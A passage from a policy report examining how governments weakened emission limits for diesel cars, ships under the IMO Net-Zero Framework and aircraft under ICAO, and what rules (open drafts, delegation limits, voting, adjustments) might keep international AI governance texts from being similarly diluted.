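Emission limits are easier to compare than most of the texts discussed so far, because they usually consist of a number and a starting date. Governments left the limits weak for cars by loosening the number, for ships by postponing the start, and for aircraft by setting the number at a level that industry already met.

### Cars: a multiple of the legal limit

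Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. The EU's Euro 6 standard allows a new diesel car to emit up to 80 milligrams of them per kilometre (mg/km). For years car makers had to meet such limits only in a laboratory, and their cars emitted much more in traffic. In 2014 the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, tested 15 modern diesel cars on the road and found that they emitted about seven times the limit on average. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had programmed cars to recognise the laboratory test.

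The EU was already preparing a test on real roads, with portable instruments attached to the car. For this test it multiplied the limit by a *conformity factor*, so a factor of 2 would let a car emit up to twice the laboratory limit. According to news reports from the time, the European Commission proposed starting with a factor of 1.6 and later lowering it to 1.2. In October 2015 a committee of member states' representatives chose higher factors.

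| Stage | Commission's proposal | Member states' decision |
|---|---|---|
| First | 80 × 1.6 = 128 mg/km | 80 × 2.1 = 168 mg/km |
| Later | 80 × 1.2 = 96 mg/km | 80 × 1.5 = 120 mg/km |

The Commission defended the adopted factors as allowing for "statistical and technical uncertainties", according to EUbusiness. Portable instruments are less precise than laboratory ones, and without a margin a car that met the limit could fail because of measurement error. But this defence covers only part of the concession. If the later factor of 1.5 was enough for measurement error, the instruments needed only 40 of the 88 mg/km that the first factor allowed above the limit, and the other 48 gave car makers more time to adapt. The EU has since reduced the margin for error to 43% and then, for models approved from September 2023, to 10%.

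BusinessGreen's *EU ordered to strengthen car emissions tests in 'landmark' court ruling* reports that the concession followed industry lobbying. *EU court says 110% NOx leniency for RDE test is illegal*, in the trade publication Global Fleet, also says that car makers persuaded the Commission. Neither article explains why member states went beyond the Commission's figures, or which ones asked for 2.1. The case probably counts as strategic dilution, because a stronger proposal was available and the companies that sought leniency stood to save money. Governments' instructions to their representatives on the committee would show how far the car makers' requests determined the vote.

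Whether the adopted factors count as a weakening depends on the baseline, as with the change of verb in the Paris climate agreement. They were weaker than both the Commission's proposal and the Euro 6 limit, but far stricter than the previous rules, under which the cars tested by the ICCT averaged well over 500 mg/km on the road and were still legal to sell.

#### Two judgments on different questions

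The cities of Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the factors in the EU's courts and won in December 2018. The General Court of the European Union ruled that the Commission had no authority to change the Euro 6 limits when it set the rules for the road test (*Press Release No 198/18*, 2018). According to Global Fleet, the judges did not accept technical difficulty for car makers as a sufficient excuse.

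Germany, Hungary and the Commission appealed, and the car makers' association, ACEA, took part in the case. In January 2022 the higher court set the judgment aside on a different ground, holding that the rule did not directly concern the three cities and that they therefore had no right to bring the case, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 2/22* (2022). Climate Case Chart's *Germany v Ville de Paris and Others* explains that, to meet this requirement, a measure must directly affect the applicant's legal situation. According to the law firm Van Bael & Bellis, the court reasoned that EU law did not stop cities from restricting local traffic by Euro 6 cars, whatever those cars emitted in the test.

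The appeal judges therefore did not decide whether the Commission had been entitled to loosen the limit, so it is a misreading to cite the 2022 judgment as approval of the conformity factors. The 2018 finding has no legal force, but nobody has refuted it.

### Ships: company employees in national delegations

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, has more power over unwilling countries than the forums that negotiate AI texts, so companies have good reason to seek influence there. Prehn (2025), in a dissertation on the IMO's decision-making, explains that a majority of states can introduce a binding rule, which states can then enforce even against ships from countries that opposed it.

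Some businesses take part in International Maritime Organization (IMO) talks as members of national delegations. *Corporate Capture of the IMO* (2017), a report by the British research group InfluenceMap, accused the shipping industry of lobbying aggressively against climate rules. It found that 31 of the 100 countries at a then-recent meeting of the IMO's environment committee had brought business representatives, according to DeSmog's *UN Shipping Climate Talks 'Captured' by Industry* (2017). gCaptain describes the same countries as represented by business figures "rather than government officials". This is a stronger claim, because a delegation can include a company adviser and still take its instructions from a ministry.

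Transparency International's *Weak governance at UN shipping agency delaying action on climate change* reports that company employees dominated some delegations to the IMO, and that no conflict-of-interest rules or code of conduct applied to them. Bunker Index (2018) gives two of the report's examples, both from July 2017. Brazil's delegation included five advisers from the mining company Vale, which has large shipping interests. Eight of the Marshall Islands' 12 representatives worked for the private company that runs the country's ship registry. According to MarineLink, the IMO replied that the make-up of delegations was "entirely a matter for the countries themselves".

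These figures are better than the ones for the European AI committee, where researchers had to search LinkedIn to find the members. But they are a poor guide to what countries later wanted. By 2025 the Marshall Islands was among the countries asking for the highest price on ships' emissions, and Brazil voted for the compromise that the IMO approved that year. The main association of shipowners, the International Chamber of Shipping, also supported a low charge on emissions.

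### The Net-Zero Framework: what the IMO approved

In 2023 the IMO's members agreed to reduce shipping's greenhouse gas emissions to net zero by around 2050. They then disagreed over how to charge shipowners for emissions. *Nations agree carbon-pricing system to steer shipping towards net-zero* (Gabbatiss, 2025) reports that more than 60 countries, led by Pacific islands, supported a levy on every tonne emitted, while China, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and others preferred a system in which ships would pay only for emissions above a target.

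The levy's supporters could probably have won a vote, according to an analysis by a Swiss commodity traders' association that Gabbatiss cites. But they wanted broader agreement, and the chair's draft for the April 2025 meeting left the levy out. Despite this concession, Saudi Arabia called for a vote, and the Net-Zero Framework passed by 63 to 16. Another 25 countries abstained, including Pacific islands that wanted a stricter text. The United States had walked out earlier that week.

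Under the framework, ships must reduce the greenhouse gases they emit per unit of energy. The rules cover ships of more than 5,000 gross tonnage, which produce 85% of international shipping's carbon dioxide, according to the IMO (2025). Each year has two targets. A ship pays $380 for each tonne by which it misses the easier target, and $100 for each tonne between the easier target and the harder one.

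The table applies different groups' proposed 2028 targets to a hypothetical ship that burns ordinary fuel and emits 100,000 tonnes a year. All the calculations use the approved prices.

| Targets for 2028 | Easier target | Harder target | Ship's yearly payment | Per tonne emitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups led by Saudi Arabia and Argentina | 1.9% cut | 3.2% cut | $0.85 million | $8.50 |
| Approved framework | 4% cut | 17% cut | $2.82 million | $28 |
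| Pacific islands | 16% cut | 100% cut | $14.48 million | $145 |

For the approved framework, the sum is 4,000 × $380 plus 13,000 × $100, which is only a little more than the $20-a-tonne levy that the shipowners' association had suggested as a starting price. Researchers at University College London (UCL) calculated that the framework would cut emissions by 10% between 2008 and 2030, while the goal in the IMO's own strategy is at least 20%. The framework was therefore a compromise even before anyone tried to stop it.

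### How a delay replaced a vote

After approving the framework, the IMO planned to adopt it formally in October 2025, and the rules would have entered into force in 2027. In August, four members of the American cabinet objected publicly. In *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries*, Rubio, Lutnick and colleagues (2025) called the framework a "global carbon tax on Americans" and complained that it would exclude fuels in which American industry leads. They warned other IMO members that the United States would "not hesitate to retaliate" if the framework succeeded.

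At the October meeting, delegates voted to adjourn for a year, by 57 to 49 with 21 abstentions according to Ship Technology. Five countries changing sides would have reversed the result. S&P Global's *IMO member states delay green bunker talks by a year* (2025) attributes the motion to Saudi Arabia, while the lawyers Lamart, Nicholls and Campbell write that Singapore moved it and Saudi Arabia asked for a vote. Who proposed the delay matters because Singapore had helped to design the framework and may simply have wanted time to rescue it.

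Adjourning was also easier for reluctant governments than rejecting the framework, because they could stop it without voting against it. Some countries that voted to adjourn had earlier supported the pricing system, as Argus Media's *IMO pushes forward with carbon pricing* (2025) reports.

Several diplomats said that American officials had threatened them. E&E News' *US accused of threatening EU diplomats in bid to kill shipping rules* cites eight anonymous envoys, officials and observers who confirmed that delegates had reported threats of personal consequences. Nine diplomats gave similar accounts in The San Juan Daily Star, and said that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had personally threatened several small Caribbean and Latin American countries with retaliation. The State Department called the accusations of bullying false. The two articles' sources may overlap, so the August statement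 is better evidence of pressure, but it does not show how many votes the pressure changed.

### The framework in late 2026

The framework survived for most of 2026. In September, Schuler's *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (2026) reported that it had come through another round largely intact, despite a push by the United States and oil producers to weaken it. In November, most of the countries that spoke at a working group still backed the two targets and a central fund, according to a UCL summary in Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026).

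Laura DiBella, who chairs the US Federal Maritime Commission, set conditions for an alternative Washington would accept, including a single target, voluntary compliance, and no carbon tax or IMO fund, according to Ship & Bunker's *US Says IMO Net-Zero Framework "Cannot Be Adopted, Will Never Be Enforced"* (2026). She put the framework's cost at $53 billion to $265 billion a year. MarineLink's *US Threatens Shipping Sanctions Over Global Carbon Tax Proposal* (2026) reports that during the next IMO meeting, in the week to 4 December, DiBella told the Financial Times she had warned countries with large ship registries of consequences worth "billions of dollars" if they backed the original plan.

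The meeting ended without a vote on the framework, but members agreed on a three-page outline as the basis for a new text. The outline is weaker on three measures, judging by the descriptions in *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (Carbon Brief, 2026) and *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026).

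| Subject | Framework of April 2025 | Outline of December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | two for each year, with figures up to 2035 | one at first, splitting into two at an unstated date, with no figures | precision −1 |
| Ships that miss a target | use spare credits or pay into a fund | may also invest in green projects and keep the returns | obligation −1 |
| Start | in force in 2027, first targets in 2028 | in force in 2029, compliance from 2030 | deadline −1 |

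A group of countries that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq proposed the idea behind the investment option. A delegate told Carbon Brief that shipping companies would choose profitable projects and that small island states would therefore benefit last. A two-year delay in payments would save the ship in the earlier example at least $5.6 million. It would cost the fund more than $20 billion, since UCL had expected the fund to receive $11 billion to $12 billion a year at first.

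The IMO's Secretary-General, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to vote, arguing that forcing the issue would make it harder to agree on the detailed rules, inspections and certificates that the system needs. His concern is reasonable because countries enforce shipping rules partly through their own registries, and The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026) reports that several countries with large registries had joined the opposition. But waiting for unity also lets a minority hold up a rule that the majority could adopt. The World Resources Institute, an American research group, blames "a handful of countries" for the deadlock in *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026). The shipowners' association was also disappointed, since its members want to know which fuels to invest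 in.

The delay meets all four conditions for strategic dilution. Members had approved a stronger text, the start has slipped by two years, and the United States campaigned openly against the text to spare Americans its costs. American officials may sincerely believe that the framework is bad policy, but they still wanted to escape an obligation. The same cannot be said of the outline, because Dominguez told members that it was "not agreed text", according to The Shipping Tribune's *IMO moves towards convergence on new rules to cut ship emissions*. Talks resume at the end of March 2027, and members could still restore the figures or weaken them further.

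### Aircraft: a limit that most new models already met

In February 2016 the environment committee of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, agreed on the first carbon dioxide standard for aircraft. It limits how much fuel an aircraft burns when cruising, with an allowance for its size. The limits apply to new designs from 2020 and to all newly built aircraft from 2028.

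The ICCT estimated that aircraft delivered in 2028 would have to burn about 4% less fuel in cruise, on average, than those delivered in 2015, an improvement of roughly 0.3% a year. A later ICCT study found that the average new aircraft already met the 2028 limit by 2019. When the US Environmental Protection Agency adopted the same limits at the end of 2020, it did not expect them to reduce emissions. Twelve American states sued for a stricter rule, and in 2023 an appeals court upheld the agency's decision.

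Defenders reply that the standard exists to stop manufacturers from returning to less efficient designs, and that it gives every country the same way to measure an aircraft's efficiency, which ICAO can use to set stricter limits later. The first argument is weaker than the second because fuel is one of an airline's largest costs, so few airlines would buy a less efficient aircraft even if no standard existed.

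ICAO's method explains much of the result. Its experts compared ten possible levels of strictness, and the committee chose levels towards the strict end for large aircraft. But ICAO bases its standards on technology that manufacturers have already proved, so all ten options stayed close to existing practice. The limit therefore looks fairly ambitious compared with the other options, and weak only compared with the aircraft that companies were already building. This does not establish strategic dilution, because ICAO's rule on proven technology is older than this standard and has a safety rationale.

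### Which mechanisms can affect AI texts

#### Loosened numbers

Most international AI texts contain qualifiers such as "where technically feasible" and "as appropriate" rather than numerical limits. These qualifiers loosen commitments much as a conformity factor of 2.1 loosened the car emission limit to 168 mg/km, but nobody can calculate by how much.

Numerical limits are more common in company frameworks and may become common in technical standards. The car makers' argument that limits need a margin for measurement error will come up again there, because safety tests have measurement error too. Suppose a standard allows a model to give dangerous help in 1 of 1,000 attempts. If a tester makes 1,000 attempts on a model exactly at the limit, the expected count is 1 and the typical random error is about 1, or 100%. With 100,000 attempts, the expected count is 100 and the typical error is about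 10, or 10%. A margin that allows only for random error should therefore shrink as testing grows, as the margin for cars did when instruments improved. A committee that kept a 100% margin after testers had moved to 100,000 attempts would need another justification for it.

#### Delays

A commitment with a deadline can be delayed even if it sets no numerical limit, as when the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. Most of the summit declarations set no deadline for safety work, so nobody can formally delay it. Governments can only neglect it, and that would leave even less of a record than the IMO's adjournment did.

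#### Limits at existing practice

AI texts are most exposed to this mechanism because drafters can write existing practice into a text without any numbers. The G7's code, for example, builds on pledges that leading companies had already made at the White House. Comparing drafts cannot reveal this, so it is better to compare the text with what companies were doing before it existed. The ICCT could do this for aircraft because fuel use is measurable for each type. Doing the same for AI would require a survey of how developers tested and secured their models before each code appeared, and the companies' own reports are too vague to supply one.

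#### When a government has reason to block a text

The shipping case also suggests that pressure on AI negotiations would increase if an international text could keep non-compliant developers out of other countries' markets. An IMO rule can affect American ships and cargo even if the United States votes against it, so the United States had to stop the rule to avoid it. At the Paris AI summit, it could refuse to sign because the statement placed no duties on American companies. If a text restricted market access, refusing to sign would not protect a country's developers, so a government that disliked the text would have a stronger reason to weaken or delay it.

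## Rules that make weakening harder, and whether they work

Negotiators can sometimes choose the rules for drafting, adopting and revising a text, even though they can rarely change what other governments want. Hardly anyone has tested such rules on AI texts, so the evidence comes mostly from tobacco control, European standards and the ozone treaties.

### Openness

The easiest remedy is to circulate drafts early. The *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1985) requires that governments receive the text of any proposed protocol at least six months before the meeting that decides on it. The host of an AI summit could likewise circulate its first draft months ahead, instead of days, and publish it at the same time.

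Attributed amendments show who asked for each change. SC 42's comment forms already record this, so publishing them would take little extra work. The forms would be more useful if they also named the employer of the expert behind each request. European standards bodies have to report on how well small firms, consumers and environmental groups are represented, and CENELEC (2022) surveyed its national committees for this purpose. But such figures do not show whether one company's staff represent several countries.

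Funding disclosures help readers weigh advice from outside the talks. For example, a Brookings article on AI standards, discussed below, discloses that Google and Meta donate to Brookings.

Openness has been better at exposing weakening than at preventing it. Public drafts of the Council of Europe's AI convention let outsiders see the clause on private companies become weaker, but did not stop it. Openness may also lead delegates to speak less frankly or move the real bargaining to private calls. One compromise is to publish drafts immediately, and to publish amendments with their proposers' names a year after adoption. That would be too late to save the text, but delegates would know that their requests would become public.

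### Limits on who takes part

Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's tobacco control treaty requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's commercial interests. WHO's *Guidelines for implementation of Article 5.3* advise officials to meet the industry only when strictly necessary, and in public where possible. They also advise governments to keep tobacco employees off their advisory committees and treaty delegations, and not to accept a voluntary code written by the industry in place of law.

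Most governments have done little of this. In *Controlling corporate influence in health policy making?* (2017), Fooks, Smith and colleagues checked 24 of the recommendations against records from 155 countries and found that governments had carried out only 16% of them. Many of the measures they found were general conflict-of-interest rules unrelated to the treaty. The study may have missed informal practices, since it relied on documents and few governments answered the researchers' questions.

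More recent evidence is mixed. STOP's *Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025* (2025), a review by campaigners, found that scores had worsened in 46 of 100 countries and improved in 34. Only nine countries had put Article 5.3 into their tobacco laws. WHO (2026) reports that the safeguards often do not cover legislators, so a company that cannot meet the health ministry can still approach members of parliament. *Firm foundation or neglected cornerstone?* (Ralston, Bialous and Collin, 2022) concludes that Article 5.3 has made the conflict of interest widely recognised, but finds limited evidence that the measures work at national level.

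The full tobacco rule would fit AI poorly. The guidelines assume an "irreconcilable conflict" between the industry and public health, whereas an AI company can make money from a safe product. Applied literally, they would have stopped governments from endorsing the companies' Seoul commitments, which later contributed to legislation. The ozone talks also succeeded without excluding industry. European chemical and aerosol associations attended the 1985 conference as observers.

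Two parts of the tobacco rule would transfer more easily. Governments could keep company employees off their delegations and refuse to treat a company's own code of conduct as a reason not to legislate.

#### The EU's rule for standards bodies

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2480* (2022) limits who may decide, but not who may draft. Since July 2023, only national standards bodies may take three decisions on standards that the European Commission requests:

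- whether to accept the request;
- whether to start the projects needed to fulfil it;
- whether to adopt, revise or withdraw the resulting standards.

Companies and other groups can still help write the standards. According to CEN and CENELEC's *The new EU Reg 2022/2480* (2023), their technical boards agreed unanimously on how to apply the rule. The rule probably changed more at the telecommunications institute ETSI, where companies are direct members, than at CEN and CENELEC, whose members are national bodies.

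For AI standards, the rule excludes little expertise but also does little to reduce companies' influence, because they can still work through the national committees and write first drafts. No study seems to have measured the rule's effect.

Barring companies from drafting would remove more of their influence but also more of their knowledge. ACGIH's current rules are a reasonable compromise, since they let a chemical producer's employee discuss the science but not draft or vote. This works only if enough independent experts can do the drafting. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that participants in that summer's meetings generally wanted more independent evaluation of AI than government safety institutes provide.

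### Votes and opt-outs

Consensus rules let one government keep a text weak, and a few governments have used them to block the listing of chrysotile asbestos under the Rotterdam Convention. Voting removes that power, but the governments that lose may leave.

In the bargaining model described earlier, an agreement among all three governments at A's limit scored 24, and a stricter one between B and C alone scored 13. If B and C could outvote A, and A stayed and complied, their stricter text would cover all the AI development in the model and score 6.5 × 6 = 39.

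Majority voting is therefore most useful where countries would lose a lot by leaving. The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), the treaty that phases out chemicals that destroy ozone, creates such a loss by banning trade in those chemicals with countries outside the treaty. An outside country is exempt from the ban only if it shows that it follows the same limits.

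The protocol's voting rule also protects minorities. Governments must first seek consensus, but as a last resort they can tighten the limits by a two-thirds majority that includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the other countries voting. If 100 developing and 50 developed countries voted, the developing countries could reach the required 100 votes alone, but they would still need 26 developed countries to agree. Even if nobody calls a vote, the rule can discourage a lone objector from bluffing, because it knows it could be outvoted.

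The first version of the rule instead required the two-thirds majority to represent at least half of total consumption of the chemicals, which gave the largest users more power to block a change. An AI rule weighted by each country's share of AI development would have the same problem and could give the United States something close to a veto.

A gentler rule lets countries opt out. Under the Vienna Convention, a country that cannot accept a new technical annex has six months to object, and the annex then applies to everyone else. This keeps reluctant countries in the treaty, but the countries that most need to change may be the ones that opt out. AI summits already work much like this, since any government can decline to sign. Voting would make more difference at the OECD or in SC 42's working groups, where an objector can weaken the text for everyone.

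### Dated promises and someone to check them

A promise is easier to enforce, or at least to criticize a breach of, if it has a deadline and names who will check it. The Seoul ministers' promise on risk thresholds had a deadline but no named checker, and it lapsed. Under the Montreal Protocol, each country must send the secretariat figures on its production, imports and exports within nine months of the end of every year. The secretariat then reports on implementation at each meeting of the parties (DeSombre 2000, *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*).

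The questions governments must answer in their reports matter as much as the reporting deadline. The tobacco treaty's reporting form asked a yes-or-no question about whether governments had measures against industry interference. Of the 155 countries that Fooks and colleagues studied, 67% answered yes, but the study found that only 16% of the recommended measures were in place. A tracker of AI commitments should therefore ask for evidence on each promise rather than a general statement of progress.

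*Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the AI summits have no secretariat and no official way to follow up on promises. Outsiders have started to fill this gap. In *Building Momentum*, published just after the New Delhi summit, the non-profit Partnership on AI promised to track past and future summit commitments and to state "exactly where we stand on implementation". The announcement gives no scoring method or date for a first result. Technology companies including Google and Microsoft founded the Partnership, so it would be judging its own founders' promises. Publishing the evidence behind each score would let others check its work.

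Counting commitments is less useful than checking them, because a count doesn't show how much they require anyone to do. The University of Toronto's G7 Research Group counts the commitments made at each G7 summit, and Bitter reports that digital matters made up 47% of the leaders' commitments in 2025. That figure shows how much attention the subject received.

Strict follow-up can also make negotiators more cautious, because a government that expects a public failing grade may promise less. A tracker should therefore record both how demanding each promise is and whether the government kept it.

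### Making the executives' standards enforceable

Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US telecommunications regulator, discusses the common standards that AI executives proposed at Évian in Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026). He would accept them only if governments and civil society help write them, governments oversee the work, and compliance is mandatory.

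Wheeler takes two models from finance. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989, writes standards against money laundering, and failure to comply can lead to blacklisting in financial markets. The Basel III rules set how much capital banks must hold, and national regulators enforce them. Wheeler wants AI standards with comparable force on matters such as access to computing power, fair treatment of application developers and audits of companies' conduct.

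Wheeler's first condition would reduce the companies' control over drafting. The second would create consequences for breaking the standards, which the G7's code of conduct lacks, but it would give companies and their governments more reason to fight over every clause, as the shipping talks showed. Enforcement therefore needs to come with open drafts and a voting rule, or the negotiators may produce an enforceable standard that requires little. Wheeler doesn't say who would decide whether an AI company had broken the rules. His examples concern competition more than dangerous capabilities, so governments would have to add safety tests themselves.

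### Starting weak and tightening later

The Vienna Convention of 1985 was a weak text. It says that its parties "shall take appropriate measures" to protect the ozone layer, which is firm wording that leaves the measures almost undefined. Negotiators had also worked on a protocol to control chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, but did not finish it. A comparison of the draft protocol with the adopted treaty would have shown a clear loss of commitments.

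However, the conference had planned the next step. In a resolution that UNEP (1985) published with the treaty, governments asked the head of the UN Environment Programme to reconvene the negotiators and authorised him to call a conference to adopt the protocol, "if possible in 1987". Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. The resolution's date was hardly firmer than the date in the Seoul ministers' promise on thresholds, but the ozone negotiators had an official in charge, a working group and an unfinished draft.

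The Montreal Protocol also made tightening the default. Under its original 1987 text, a cut in CFCs to half their 1986 level would take effect unless a two-thirds majority, representing two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. Governments that wanted to avoid the cut therefore had to build a large coalition. Default dates can still be postponed, as EU lawmakers did with the fixed dates in the AI Act by passing another law.

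The most unusual clause allows *adjustments*, which change the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers. An adjustment binds every party about six months after official notice, including those that voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it. The *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* record, for example, that in December 1995 governments lowered a number in the formula that caps one group of chemicals from 3.1 to 2.8, effective the following August. Earlier adjustments had changed developed countries' obligation from halving their use of the main CFCs by 1999 to ending it by 1996.

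Adding new chemicals is slower, because it requires an amendment that binds only the countries that ratify it. According to DeSombre, 170 countries had joined the protocol by September 1999, but only 99 had ratified the 1992 amendments.

Some clauses have partial counterparts in AI texts.

| Ozone clause | What it does | Closest AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Planned next negotiation | sets a date and puts someone in charge | the Seoul promise on thresholds, with a date but nobody in charge |
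| Expert review at least every four years | gives governments a basis for changing the limits | the International AI Safety Report, which no government has to act on |
| Adjustments | tighten limits for all parties without ratification | none in the international texts |
| Trade bans with outsiders | make it costly to stay out | none in the international texts |
| Essential-use exemptions | let the parties jointly decide who may exceed a limit | "as appropriate", which leaves the decision to each developer |

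The Council of Europe's AI convention works almost the opposite way, since an amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it. The EU's AI Act is closer to the ozone model, because the Commission can add uses to the list of high-risk AI systems without a new law, unless Parliament or the member states object. But the Act is the law of one bloc, and the Commission can also remove uses from the list.

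The ozone treaties worked. The United Nations (2018) reported that the ozone layer was healing and would probably recover around mid-century. But DeSombre warns that the problem was unusually easy to solve. It involved a limited group of man-made chemicals, and scientists resolved their main doubts fairly quickly. American manufacturers expected strict laws at home and hoped to sell substitutes abroad, so they came to support international limits. AI developers have no obvious substitute to sell for a model that is too dangerous to release. Negotiators who hope to tighten a weak AI text later should therefore accept it only if it contains the clauses that make tightening possible.

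### Reading a new draft

Readers can answer all but the last question in the checklist below from the draft alone. The example is an invented sentence: "Participants encourage developers of advanced AI systems to share safety test results with relevant partners, as appropriate."

| Question | Answer for this sentence |
|---|---|
| Who has to act? | developers of "advanced" systems, a term without a definition |
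| How firmly? | "encourage", step 2 on the ladder of verbs |
| What is the least they could do and still comply? | nothing, if they decide that sharing is not appropriate |
| By when? | no date |
| Who can check? | nobody, because the partners need not publish anything |
| Who decides on exceptions? | each developer |
| How can governments tighten it later? | no review and no next step |
| What did the previous draft say, and who asked for the change? | the host would have to supply the draft and the amendments |

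A stronger version could still be voluntary: "Developers should publish the results of their tests for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks within 30 days of releasing a model. They should withhold a result only if the summit secretariat agrees. The secretariat will list missing reports every January, and governments will review the required tests every two years."

Governments at the summits would first have to create a secretariat with enough expertise to judge such requests. If they did not want to pay for one, they could give the job to an existing body such as the OECD, which already collects company reports under the G7 code.
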